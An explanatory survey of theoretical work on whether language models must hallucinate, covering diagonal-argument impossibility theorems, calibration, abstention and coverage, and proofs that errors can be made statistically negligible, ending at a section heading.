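# Can language models be free of hallucination, and how does the scope of their task affect this?

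## What it would mean for a language model to be free of hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to other text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers call a model's output a hallucination when it is plausible but false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday in May 2025. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

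Since 2023, several theorists have studied whether developers could ever eliminate hallucination completely. Some show that it is inevitable, in certain cases even for a model trained on error-free text. Others show that a model can avoid it or make it arbitrarily rare. These results are compatible because they use different definitions of hallucination and different assumptions about how much the model must do.

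### How a model comes to produce text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", for instance, a model might put 0.80 on "Canberra" and 0.15 on "Sydney". A program that picks the next token at random according to these probabilities will then write "Sydney" about three times in twenty. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

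$$D(t_1 \dots t_m) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} D(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1})$$

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) treats a language model as just a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The same distribution can predict someone else's text or generate new text, but one that is useful for prediction can produce false statements when used for generation. The paper's example is a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. On a phone keyboard, it helps to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But a model that composes such sentences freely will mostly write false ones, because very few of the possible combinations of person, lunch, place and day ever happened.

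Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust it to assign higher probability to the text in a very large collection, which produces a base model. This objective depends only on resemblance to the training text, not on truth. Post-training then changes how the base model responds, for example by rewarding answers that people rate more highly.

Post-training can lower the rate of hallucination, but Kalai and Vempala note that it tends to make a model less calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the frequencies in the data less closely. (A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The exact definition for language models varies from theorem to theorem.) Post-training can also raise the rate of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes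 hallucinations* that tests which score only accuracy reward unwarranted guessing. A proof about base models therefore does not automatically apply to the products people use.

### Prompts, truth and refusal

A prompt is the text to which a model responds, such as a user's question. Judging a response wrong requires a ground truth, the rule that determines which responses are correct for each prompt. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a function that gives each prompt exactly one correct response. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each prompt a set of acceptable responses, which suits a question about the capital of South Africa, since the country has three.

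A ground truth can also go out of date. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) gives the example of someone who has learned that the capital of China is Chang'an, which was once true, although the capital is now Beijing. Xu classes this error as outdated knowledge rather than hallucination.

Abstention is an explicit refusal to give a definite answer, such as "I don't know". Most of the theorists who allow for it do not count it as an error, which makes hallucination easy to avoid. A system that abstains on every input never hallucinates, as Imamura (2026) observes in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, but it is useless. Kalai and colleagues mention another degenerate case, a model that copies a random passage from an error-free training collection.

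A claim that a model avoids errors means little unless we also know the model's coverage, which is the set or share of in-scope questions to which it gives a definite answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Given 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 correct answers and makes 5 errors, and the second gives 7,200 correct answers and makes 800 errors. The first model has a much lower rate of hallucination, but that doesn't show it is better at recognising doubtful cases, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

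### Perfect data can still be incomplete

Several of the theorems assume perfect data, meaning training data that contain no false statements. Real collections of text contain many, so the assumption makes errors easier for a model to avoid. If a model must err even with perfect data, false statements in the training data cannot fully explain its errors.

But a collection can be free of falsehood and still leave out most facts. For example, it might correctly name the capitals of 150 of the 193 member states of the United Nations and never mention the other 43. A model that has learned only from this collection would have no basis for naming the missing capitals. For some kinds of fact, such omissions would not matter. Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from rules it has learned elsewhere. Capitals are mostly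 arbitrary, since no rule leads from the name "Australia" to "Canberra".

Theorists measure the gap by the missing mass, which is the total probability, under the true distribution, of statements that do not appear in the training data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, describe it as a measure of how incomplete the data are relative to their source. It weights each fact by how often it comes up, so the 43 missing countries might account for only 2% of the probability if people seldom write about them. Researchers cannot measure the missing mass directly from the data, because it concerns statements that are absent. They usually estimate it with the singleton rate, which is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 30 countries appear only once in a collection of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, the estimate is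 3%. The idea is that facts appearing only once were nearly left out, so their number indicates how many others were.

A collection of text can also be complete but contain falsehoods. For example, it might name a capital for every country but give Sydney as Australia's. Correcting the text would fix the falsehood and collecting more text would fill gaps, but fixing one defect would not fix the other.

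### Four claims that sound alike

The statement that language models always hallucinate can mean any of the following:

1. A model errs on at least one input.
2. A model errs on infinitely many inputs.
3. A model errs with at least some minimum probability.
4. A model errs often in use.

A single wrong birthday shows that a particular model errs somewhere. The formal definition of hallucination by Xu and colleagues also concerns whether any error exists. Under it, a model hallucinates with respect to a ground truth if, however far its training has gone, its output differs from the correct one on at least one input. They also prove a version with infinitely many such inputs.

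A model could fail on infinitely many inputs and still almost never fail in use. Suzuki and colleagues show this with an example of the following kind. Suppose a model's inputs are whole numbers drawn at random, with probability 1/2 for the number 1, 1/4 for 2, 1/8 for 3 and so on. If the model fails only on numbers above 20, it fails on infinitely many inputs, but less than once in a million draws. Conversely, a model that gets only one question wrong, about Australia, will be wrong a tenth of the time if a tenth of its users ask that question.

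A minimum probability of error is therefore a separate claim, and it makes sense only if we specify what the probability is taken over. For Suzuki and colleagues, it is the chance that the output falls outside the acceptable set when the input comes from a given distribution of prompts. For Kalai and Vempala, whose main setting has no prompts, it is the probability a model places on false statements. They also point out that a probability above zero means little by itself, because a model that gives every possible string some probability, as language models commonly do, gives some to false strings. If the total is tiny, the errors will be too rare to notice, so a lower bound matters only if it is not negligible.

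How often a product errs in use depends on the questions people send, what post-training has changed, whether the system can search the web or consult a database, and how readily it abstains. Even a large lower bound would therefore not show what that rate is. Only measurement can, and results from one set of questions may not predict results on another.

### Three kinds of breadth

The word "scope" is similarly ambiguous. For example, if a model's only job is to answer questions about capital cities, that job can be broad or narrow in three respects.

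The range of questions is the set of inputs the model is expected to handle. A narrow range might be the 193 questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", one for each member state of the United Nations. The model's designers could widen it to include former capitals, provinces, or any question a user might type, even one about the capital of a country that doesn't exist. Narrowing the range differs from lowering coverage. If the model replies "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Australia, its coverage falls but the question stays in range. The designers narrow the range when they exclude Australia, and the model's answers about it then no longer count.

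The range of possible truths is the set of ground truths that a single training method must be able to learn, whichever one turns out to be real. For the same 193 questions, if the designers copy a reliable atlas into the program, there is one possible truth and nothing left to learn. If they instead have a list of each country's cities by size, and know only that the capital is either always the largest city or always the second largest, there are two possible truths, and a single example settles all 193 answers. If each country has ten candidate cities and any of them could be the capital, independently of the other countries, there are 10^193 possible truths. After 150 correct examples, 10^43 remain, all equally consistent with the data.

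This second kind of breadth is easy to overlook in a theorem. Xu and colleagues ask whether one fixed training procedure could produce an error-free model for any ground truth at all, which is a much stronger demand than success in the actual world. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, state the range openly: their algorithm receives a list of candidate languages, possibly an infinite one, and knows only that the real language is somewhere on it. (A "language" here is just a set of valid strings.)

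The range of output is how much of the valid output the model must be able to produce, which matters when a prompt has many good answers. A model that always responds to "name a capital city" with "Paris" is never wrong. If its designers require that every capital have some chance of appearing, the model must also name cities about which it may have learned little. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require their algorithm to keep producing strings it has not yet seen, so it cannot keep repeating one answer, but its output may still come from an ever smaller part of the language. They compare this narrowing with mode collapse, the tendency of some generative models to produce only a few kinds of output.

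A theorem can be broad in one of these three respects and narrow in the others. A system with a fixed atlas, the 193 standard questions and one accepted answer to each is narrow in all three, and an ordinary lookup table would answer the questions without error.

### The main positions

Xu and colleagues argue that any computable language model must hallucinate if people use it as a general problem solver. Bowen Xu also thinks hallucination is inevitable, but because an intelligent system works in an open world, where future tasks and conditions are not fixed in advance and may differ from past data. Suzuki and colleagues accept that errors on infinitely many inputs are unavoidable in the worst case, but argue that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of these errors negligible.

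Kalai and Vempala hold that a calibrated model must produce falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a certain rate, even after training on perfect data. Das and Srivastava link hallucination to a simpler property than calibration, that of producing statements outside the training data. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a tension between valid output and broad output. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas studied this tension in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), and theorists are still working out how much breadth is compatible with validity, most recently in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

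Imamura holds that a model can avoid error by abstaining, but that this limits its coverage in sufficiently expressive formal domains. Kalai and colleagues go further and call hallucination inevitable only for base models, because a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer what those two cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, takes the same position but adds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions have no answer that a model could find.

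## The argument that a general problem solver must sometimes be wrong

Xu and colleagues prove that no single training procedure can produce an error-free model for every possible ground truth. The proof relies on a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others, and it draws on work about learning machines from the 1960s and 1970s. The result holds regardless of how the model works inside, how much data it receives or how users word their prompts.

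### A world made of one function

Xu and colleagues define truth by a function $f$ instead of by the real world, because nobody has a complete formal theory of what sentences mean. The function assigns a single correct output $f(s)$ to every input $s$. The inputs are all the finite strings of tokens, so one can arrange them in an endless list $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ The *formal world* of $f$ is the set of all pairs $(s, f(s))$. The function must be computable, meaning that some program works out $f(s)$ in a finite number of steps for every $s$.

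Training samples are pairs from this set, such as a question about the sum of the binary numbers 10 and 11 together with the answer "101". The answers come directly from $f$, so the data contain no errors. The model receives the samples one at a time, and $h^{[i]}$ is the model $h$ after $i$ samples. Developers may stop after any finite number of samples and take as long as they like. The model, too, must be computable and produce some output for every input.

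In this notation, a model $h$ hallucinates with respect to $f$ if each of its training states gets at least one input wrong:

$$\forall i\ \exists s:\quad h^{[i]}(s) \neq f(s)$$

This definition allows errors during training, because a model counts as free of hallucination if it reaches a single error-free state. Suppose $f$ is 0 everywhere except on some finite number of inputs. A model that repeats the samples it has seen and answers 0 to everything else might err a million times before it has seen all the exceptions, but it never errs after that, so it does not hallucinate with respect to $f$.

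In another way the definition is very strict. Any output that differs from $f(s)$ counts as a hallucination, including obvious gibberish and a correct answer in different words. "I don't know" also counts, unless it is the correct output.

### The diagonal construction

Suppose there are three trained models and three questions, each with a whole number as its answer. Someone who wants all three models to fail can look at their outputs before choosing the correct answers. For Question 1, they set the correct answer to Model A's output plus one. They do the same with Model B's output for Question 2 and Model C's output for Question 3.

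| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 3 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | **2** | 6 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | **5** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Each model gets one question wrong, the one on the diagonal (in bold). The construction guarantees only these errors. The models are right everywhere else in this example, but they could be wrong there too.

Theorem 1 extends the table to infinitely many rows and columns. For any set of models that a program can list, there is a computable ground truth on which every training state of every model in the set errs at least once. According to Xu and colleagues, all current language models belong to such a set because they run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Each row of the table is one training state, so a single model fills many rows,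 one for its untrained state, one for after the first sample, and so on. In the ground truth, the correct answer to question $k$ is some string other than the output of state $k$. This ground truth is computable because a program can find state $k$, run it on question $k$ and print something different.

A trained state's output depends on its training samples, which come from the ground truth being constructed. The construction can avoid circularity by settling the answers one at a time. With the numbering that Xu and colleagues use, and with samples arriving in the order of the list, state $k$ has seen at most the answers to questions $0$ to $k-1$. These are settled before question $k$ comes up, so state $k$'s output on that question is settled too, and the construction can choose a different answer as the ground truth.

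One error per model might be negligible, so Theorem 2 makes the correct answer differ from the outputs of all the states listed so far, not just one. In the small table, the correct answer could be one more than the largest number in the column, counting only the models down to the diagonal. The answer to Question 1 is still 5. For Question 2, the outputs counted are 3 and 2, so the answer is 4. For Question 3, they are 6, 6 and 5, so the answer is 7. Model A is now certain to be wrong from Question 1 onward, Model B from Question 2 and Model C from Question 3. In the endless table, every state is wrong on all questions from some point on, and therefore on infinitely many questions.

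Theorem 3 applies this to any computable model, whether or not it belongs to some convenient set. A single model and its training states already form a list, so for every computable model there is a computable ground truth on which all its states err infinitely often. This ground truth can be a different one for each model. Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger version in which one ground truth defeats every language model, though they consider the result no practical issue. (If the models include all computable functions, such a truth cannot itself be computable, because the program that computed it would be a model without errors.)

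The argument also applies to a model that checks its own output and to a group of models that vote on an answer. Each of these systems is itself a computable model, so there is some ground truth for which it gives wrong answers. Xu and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning, larger models and more training data may reduce hallucination but cannot eliminate it.

They also prove a version about ranking a collection of items, such as films. The model learns how the first $2n$ items rank among themselves, and must then judge which of two new items comes first. Whichever it picks, the construction ranks the other first. The model then learns the true positions of both, faces the next pair, and is wrong again. It can't infer the order of the two new items from the positions of the old ones, so any answer is a guess. If coin tosses decided the order, the model would guess right half the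 time, but here the construction chooses the order after each guess to make it wrong.

### What the proof needs

The theorem shows that for any training method, there is a ground truth that defeats it, though a different method might handle that truth perfectly well. Bowen Xu accepts that the theorems are valid but objects that a model can always be wrong in an adversarial world. This seems right as far as it goes. For any forecasting method, some possible sequence of weather would prove it wrong every day, but that doesn't show that a forecaster will do badly with the weather we actually get.

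The proof also needs an infinite supply of questions. Suppose we add a fourth row to the small table for a model that has seen all three correct answers and repeats them. The construction would need a fourth question to make this model wrong, and there isn't one. On any finite list, a model that memorises its samples makes no errors once it has seen the whole list, even if the truth is chosen after the method is fixed. For the 193 questions about capitals, 193 correct samples are enough, whether there are two possible truths or $10^{193}$.

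Bowen Xu points out that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so the number of possible inputs is finite and enough data could in theory remove every error. He is correct, but this is little help with open-ended prompts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{4699}$ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, and nobody could collect or store the answers. A lookup table is practical for a short list of questions, but for a chatbot Xu's argument shows only that Theorem 3 does not strictly apply.

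The assumption that each question has just one correct answer matters less. Bowen Xu criticises it because different sentences can have the same meaning, but *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) contains a version of the diagonal argument in which a question may have many correct answers. The construction takes the model's most probable response and defines it as wrong and every other response as correct.

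If "I don't know" were an acceptable answer to every question, the construction would not produce an error from a model that always gave this answer. So the single-answer assumption matters mainly because it makes refusals count as errors.

Finally, the range of possible truths must include every computable function. This is the most delicate assumption, because an error-free method exists even for some very large ranges.

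### Truths that a program can list

E. Mark Gold founded the study of this kind of learning with *Language identification in the limit* (1967). By his criterion, a learner succeeds if all its guesses after some finite time are correct, even if it can't detect when that time has come. Theorists still use this criterion, for instance in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025).

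One method that meets the criterion is learning by enumeration. As *Beyond Identification by Enumeration*, a chapter of the textbook *Systems That Learn*, explains, the learner has a fixed list of hypotheses and always guesses the first one that is consistent with the data so far. Suppose the list begins with these four rules:

1. The output is always 0.
2. The output equals the input.
3. The output is the square of the input.
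4. The output is twice the input.

Suppose also that the real rule is to square the input. The learner first sees that 0 gives 0 and guesses "always 0". Then it sees that 1 gives 1, which rules out that guess, so it moves on to "equals the input". When it sees that 2 gives 4, it moves on to the square, and it keeps that guess because every later example fits it.

This works for any list that contains the truth. Every wrong hypothesis ahead of the truth disagrees with it on some input, and the learner drops the hypothesis once that input appears in the data. If the truth is in position $n$, the learner changes its guess at most $n-1$ times. Gold showed that the method succeeds for every class of computable functions that a program can list. Xu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for language models in Theorem E3. For every such class, some model can learn any truth in it without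 error from a finite number of samples.

Their Theorem E2 gives the converse, that all the truths a given model can learn without error belong to a class that a program can list. In the proof, a program goes through all possible finite sets of training samples, trains the model on each, and records the resulting function, corrected if necessary to agree with the samples. If the model can learn some truth without error, it does so from one of these sets, so that truth appears on the list. Together, the two theorems show that one training method can succeed for every truth in a range if, and only if, a program can list a class of computable functions that includes them all.

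Gold conjectured that learning by enumeration could identify any class that some other method could. This is false for learners in general, whose guesses may be programs that run forever on some inputs. But Theorem E2 implies that it is true for language models as Xu and colleagues define them, because those models always produce an output.

A function is *total computable* if some program produces its output for every input. These functions are countable, meaning that there are no more of them than whole numbers, because programs are finite texts and can be listed by length, then alphabetically. However, a learner can't simply work through this list, because many programs run forever on some inputs and the learner might wait forever for an output. It needs a list that contains only programs that always finish.

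No program can produce such a list without leaving some functions out. Suppose one could, and let $p_n$ be the $n$th function on its list. Now define a new function:

$$g(n) = p_n(n) + 1$$

To compute $g(n)$, we find the $n$th function on the list, apply it to $n$ and add one. This always finishes, so $g$ is a total computable function and must be on the list, say in position 12. But then $g(12)$ equals both $p_{12}(12)$ and $p_{12}(12)+1$, which is impossible. This is the diagonal argument again. The complete list exists as a mathematical object, but no program can print it, so no learner can work through it.

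The impossibility in Theorem 3 therefore disappears if we restrict the possible truths in the right way. One such restriction is to the functions that some program can compute within $2^n$ steps for inputs of length $n$. A program can list these functions by taking every possible program and adding a clock that stops it if it hasn't finished in time and makes it print a fixed string. By Theorem E3, one method can then learn any of these functions without error. The same is true for any other time limit that a program can calculate, even one longer than any computer could ever run.

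Such a method would be useless in practice. If the shortest program for the truth is 1,000 bits long, about $2^{1000}$ candidates could come before it on the list, and the learner might have to eliminate all of them. So we can't learn much from either theorem about what developers can achieve with feasible amounts of data and computing power.

### Tasks that take too long

The ground truths in the diagonal construction are artificial, because they are defined to contradict models' outputs. Xu and colleagues therefore also list tasks that people might actually set. They argue that if a task needs more computing time than a model has, the model must get some cases wrong.

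| Task | Models that must err | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List all strings of length $n$ over two characters | Polynomial-time models | Takes at least about $2^n$ steps |
| Subset sum: decide whether some of $n$ given whole numbers add up to a target | Polynomial-time models | NP-complete, if P ≠ NP |
| Satisfiability: decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true | Polynomial-time models | NP-complete, if P ≠ NP |
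| Decide whether one formula of propositional logic follows from another | Polynomial-time models | Co-NP-complete, if P ≠ NP |
| Decide statements about whole numbers that involve only addition and order (Presburger arithmetic) | Models with running time up to about $2^n$ | Takes at least $2^{2^{cn}}$ steps for some $c > 0$ |
| Decide whether one formula of first-order logic follows from another | All computable models | Undecidable |
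| Learn every computable ordering | All computable models | Diagonal construction |
| Solve every computable problem | All computable models | Theorem 3 |

"P ≠ NP" is the widely believed but unproved assumption that no polynomial-time program can solve the NP-complete problems. A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case.

Undecidable problems lie outside the formal world, since their ground truths are not computable. They make a better case in one respect, because nobody chooses the truth after seeing the model. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, consider the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. They show that any computable model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many,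 a program could look up the right answers to those in a table and use the model for the rest. That program would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A model that may abstain can avoid these errors, but only by leaving some cases unanswered.

The results about running time hold only for inputs that are long enough. A polynomial-time model must fail to list all strings of length $n$ for some $n$, but we can't tell from the theory whether it first fails at 7 or at 7,000. The results also assume that the length of the model's output does not grow exponentially, because a model that could keep writing for as long as the list required would not count as polynomial-time.

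Xu and colleagues tested the listing task on five models between December 2023 and May 2024. They asked for every string of a given length over the letters a and b, up to length 7, or over a, b and c, up to length 5. Each model had three attempts at each list and passed if at least one attempt included every required string and no others, even if it contained duplicates. They told the models to answer directly and not with a script.

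| Model | Longest success with two letters | Longest success with three letters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Length 2 (4 strings) | Length 1 (3 strings) |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Length 3 (8 strings) | Length 3 (27 strings) |
| GPT-3.5 | Length 5 (32 strings) | Length 3 (27 strings) |
| GPT-4, version of June 2023 | Length 6 (64 strings) | Length 4 (81 strings) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, version of April 2024 | Length 6 (64 strings) | Length 5 (243 strings) |

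All five failed at length 7 with two letters. Xu and colleagues present the results as consistent with their theory, but were surprised that the models failed on such short lists. A complete answer has 128 strings, or 896 characters without separators, which is far less than any of the models could handle. GPT-4 Turbo also listed all 243 strings of length 5 over a, b and c, but failed when the letters were x, y and z. A limit on running time cannot explain this pattern. The models more likely lost track of which strings they had already written.

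Another experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this reading. Given five examples, the models had to return the first, second or fifth character of a string. The task is easy to compute, and Xu and colleagues use it as an example of what a model could learn without error. All five models could return the first character, but Llama 2 failed on the second, and none could reliably return the fifth character of a string of 256 or more characters. The models evidently failed at a task well within the limits that the theorems set. These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so they don't show how current models would do.

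### Models that abstain or have outside help

Xu and colleagues state two exceptions to their conclusion, one of which is that a model never hallucinates if it never answers a question outside its training data. But once the model answers a single unseen question, even if it refused earlier ones, there is some formal world in which that answer is wrong. This is true, but it means only that the training data did not logically settle the answer, which may well be right in the actual world.

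The other exception is a model that receives information about the truth from elsewhere, such as a database, a search engine or rules written by programmers. Theorem 3 does not apply to it, because the theorem covers models that learn only from input-output pairs. Xu and colleagues think this outside help could be effective, though they consider its scalability in real tasks an open problem. They also argue that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without such help or human control.

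A database can make a difference, even though a model with a database is still a computable system, because whoever compiled it already knew something about which of the possible truths is the real one. A system with an atlas, for example, no longer has to handle worlds in which the capitals are different. A database that would be the same whatever the truth was would make no difference, because the diagonal construction could treat the model and the database as one larger model. A tool that only adds computing power, such as a program that lists strings, can help a model with the slow tasks in the table above, but not with Theorem 3.

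### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues also claim that hallucination is inevitable in the real world, because the formal world is part of it and because real models are less powerful than the ones in the proof. The second reason is sound, because if no computable model can do something, a slower one with less data can't either.

The first reason is weaker because the theorems show only that every model fails in some possible world, which may not be the real one. Xu and colleagues would still need to show that real users ask questions whose answers behave like the function in the proof.

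If a model must always answer, and always gives the same answer to the same question, a user can construct a question that it will get wrong. The user writes a program that asks the model "What will this program print?" and reads the answer. The program then prints "yes" if the answer was "no", and prints "no" otherwise, so whatever the model answers is wrong. The correct answer is a fact about a program, so the argument doesn't require imagining a different world. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* makes a similar point, calling such a question a "nemesis" query and tracing the limit to logical self-reference.

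If a "general problem solver" is a system that must answer every question, it must sometimes be wrong. But a person would also fail if they had to predict the output of a machine that reads the prediction and prints the opposite. This kind of error is harmless and has little in common with the hallucinations that worry users.

Those errors often concern questions that are computationally trivial. A list of people and their birthdays is a finite table, and any computer could store the correct one. Computational difficulty therefore does not explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not account for hallucination on problems within a model's computational abilities. Their theorems also do not bound how often a model errs.

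### Two other arguments for inevitability

In *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024) argue more broadly that every stage of a language model's work, from the collection of training data to the final fact-check, has some probability of producing a hallucination, and that no technique can reduce that probability to zero.

Their argument about training data uses a sentence in the style of the logician Kurt Gödel, in which the model states that there are true facts outside its training database. If the sentence is false, the model has produced a falsehood. If it is true, they argue, the model cannot verify it from its data, which they also count as a hallucination. But the sentence is true, since no finite database contains every fact. The argument therefore works only if a true statement can be a hallucination, and only for a model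 that produces the sentence.

For the later stages, Banerjee and colleagues rely on undecidable problems. They argue that no program can predict in general whether a language model will stop, so a model cannot predict what it will generate and can therefore generate anything, including falsehoods. The last step does not follow. The halting problem shows that no single method can predict the behaviour of every program, but we can predict the behaviour of many particular programs. For example, a program that prints "Canberra" and stops will never print "Sydney". Developers can also make any model stop by limiting the number of tokens it may write, and they commonly do.

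Models can usually produce almost any text, but only because they give every token some probability, which may be too small to matter. So Banerjee and colleagues add little to the diagonal argument, which is more careful and more general.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, pictures a model as an auction in which its internal components, each with partial knowledge, bid to influence the answer. Ideally, he argues, the components would report their knowledge truthfully, their contributions would balance so that the process creates no unsupported information, every component with relevant knowledge would have reason to take part, and the answer would be the best that the available knowledge allows. He uses a theorem from economics about auctions to prove that these four properties cannot all hold when the components compete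 over a relevant fact that they all possess.

Karpowicz proves a related result for components that each give a probability for the next token. A common penalty for such forecasts is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the token that actually comes next. Suppose two components gave that token probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Their penalties are 1.61 and 0.22, which average 0.92. If the model averages the two forecasts, it gives the token a probability of 0.5, and its penalty is 0.69. Karpowicz calls the difference of about 0.22 excess confidence, because the combined forecast does better than its parts on average. With this penalty, the difference is above zero whenever the components give different probabilities to the token that comes next.

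However, the difference is the same whether that token makes the sentence true or false. Karpowicz defines hallucination as a violation of his ideal principles, and he says he does not prove that the output must be incorrect or that every model or query must fail. The auction result also depends on restricting what the model can say. If one of the available responses could express all the relevant truth, the properties would no longer conflict. His theorems may be useful for studying how a model combines what it knows, but they leave open whether it could avoid false statements.

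## The reply that errors can be made as rare as one likes

Suzuki and colleagues accept that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs for some ground truth, but they deny that this explains any practical problem. In a paper posted in February 2025 and revised that May, they prove that a suitable training method with enough good data can make the probability of error as small as one likes. The method in their proof is too crude to use and needs an enormous amount of data.

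Suzuki and colleagues can answer Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli only if one method and one kind of data work for every ground truth. So they can't assume, as Gold did, that the truth comes from a convenient list. Nobody can guarantee that the rules for a correct answer are on such a list, or even that they are computable.

### What the theorem promises

Let $\Sigma$ be an alphabet and $\Sigma^*$ the set of all finite strings over it. The ground truth gives each prompt $s$ a nonempty set $F_0(s)$ of acceptable outputs. A model $h$ always gives the same output for the same prompt, and it hallucinates on $s$ if $h(s)$ is not in $F_0(s)$. Their Theorem 8 is the stronger diagonal result already mentioned, in which one ground truth makes every computable model hallucinate on infinitely many prompts.

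Theorem 8 does not involve probability. Suzuki and colleagues bring it in by supposing that prompts come at random from some distribution $\mu$. The hallucination probability of a model is then

$$\mathrm{HP}_\mu(h) = \Pr(h(S) \notin F_0(S)),$$

where $S$ is a prompt drawn from $\mu$.

The training data must be *qualified*, meaning that the training prompts are drawn independently from $\mu$, the distribution that users' prompts also come from, and that every answer is acceptable and depends only on its own prompt. Suzuki and colleagues admit that error-free answers are a strong assumption, but say the result essentially survives if the most frequent answer to each prompt is acceptable.

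The guarantee has two tolerances. The model's hallucination probability must stay below the first, $\varepsilon_H$. The second, $\varepsilon_T$, limits how often training may fail because of an unlucky draw of training data. With both at 1%, at least 99 in 100 training runs must produce a model that hallucinates on fewer than 1% of prompts.

Hallucinations are *uniformly* negligible over a class of distributions if, for any tolerances, some number of examples is enough to meet them for every distribution in the class and every ground truth. They are *non-uniformly* negligible if that number may depend on the distribution. In that case, enough data will keep hallucinations within the tolerances, but nobody can say beforehand how much is needed.

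The main result (Theorem 21) is that a single training method makes hallucinations non-uniformly negligible over all distributions of prompts. The same method makes them uniformly negligible if we know enough about prompt lengths, namely a function $C(n)$ that rises towards 1 such that at least a share $C(n)$ of prompts have $n$ characters or fewer.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

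Theorems 8 and 21 can both hold because, as in the earlier example with whole numbers, an infinite set can have very little probability. In general, if each whole number $i$ from 0 upward has probability $(1/2)^{i+1}$, the numbers from $m$ upward have a total probability of

$$\sum_{i=m}^{\infty} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{i+1} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m.$$

(The paper itself gives $i$ the probability $(1/2)^i$, which would add up to 2. Suzuki's lecture slides have the corrected version.)

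The probabilities of all possible prompts add up to 1, so for any tolerance, however small, some finite set of prompts has a total probability within that tolerance of 1. A model needs to be right only on those prompts to keep its error rate within the tolerance.

A model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still rarely fail in use, since all the failures could be on prompts of more than a million characters that nobody ever sends. So Mohsin and colleagues are wrong to draw the opposite conclusion from the diagonal argument when they write that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, "not just rare edge cases".

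### A program that only memorises

Suzuki and colleagues prove Theorem 21 with a program they call the Rote Memorizer. During training it stores every prompt with its answer. If a user's prompt is in the store, the program returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. It doesn't generalise, so if its training included "2+3" but not "3+2", it returns an empty string for "3+2". It stores answers to only finitely many of the infinitely many possible prompts.

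It can still do well because the prompts missing from its store tend to be rare. Suppose users send only three prompts, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After ten random examples, the rarest prompt has a 35% chance of not having appeared, and the middle one has a 3% chance. If an empty reply is always wrong, the average hallucination probability is 4.3%. After 50 examples, it is about 0.05%. This average is the expected missing mass over prompts, the quantity that the singleton rate estimates.

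The general proof splits the permitted error $\varepsilon_H$ into two halves:

1. Choose a length $n$ such that longer prompts have a total probability below $\varepsilon_H/2$, and ignore them. Let $k$ be the number of strings of length $n$ or less.
2. Rank these $k$ strings by probability. Starting from the least likely, discard strings for as long as their total probability stays below $\varepsilon_H/2$.
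3. Each string that remains has a probability of at least $\varepsilon_H/2k$. Otherwise the least likely of them would have gone too.
4. The chance that $m$ random examples all miss a particular remaining string is therefore at most $(1-\varepsilon_H/2k)^m$, which is at most $e^{-m\varepsilon_H/2k}$.
5. At most $k$ strings remain, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $k\,e^{-m\varepsilon_H/2k}$.

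This last quantity is below $\varepsilon_T$ as soon as

$$m > \frac{2k}{\varepsilon_H}\ln\frac{k}{\varepsilon_T}.$$

With that many examples, the program has probably memorised every string that remains, so it can err only on the ones set aside in steps 1 and 2. The proof holds whatever the correct answers are, even if they are the solutions to an undecidable problem, because the program only has to copy them.

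### How many examples it needs

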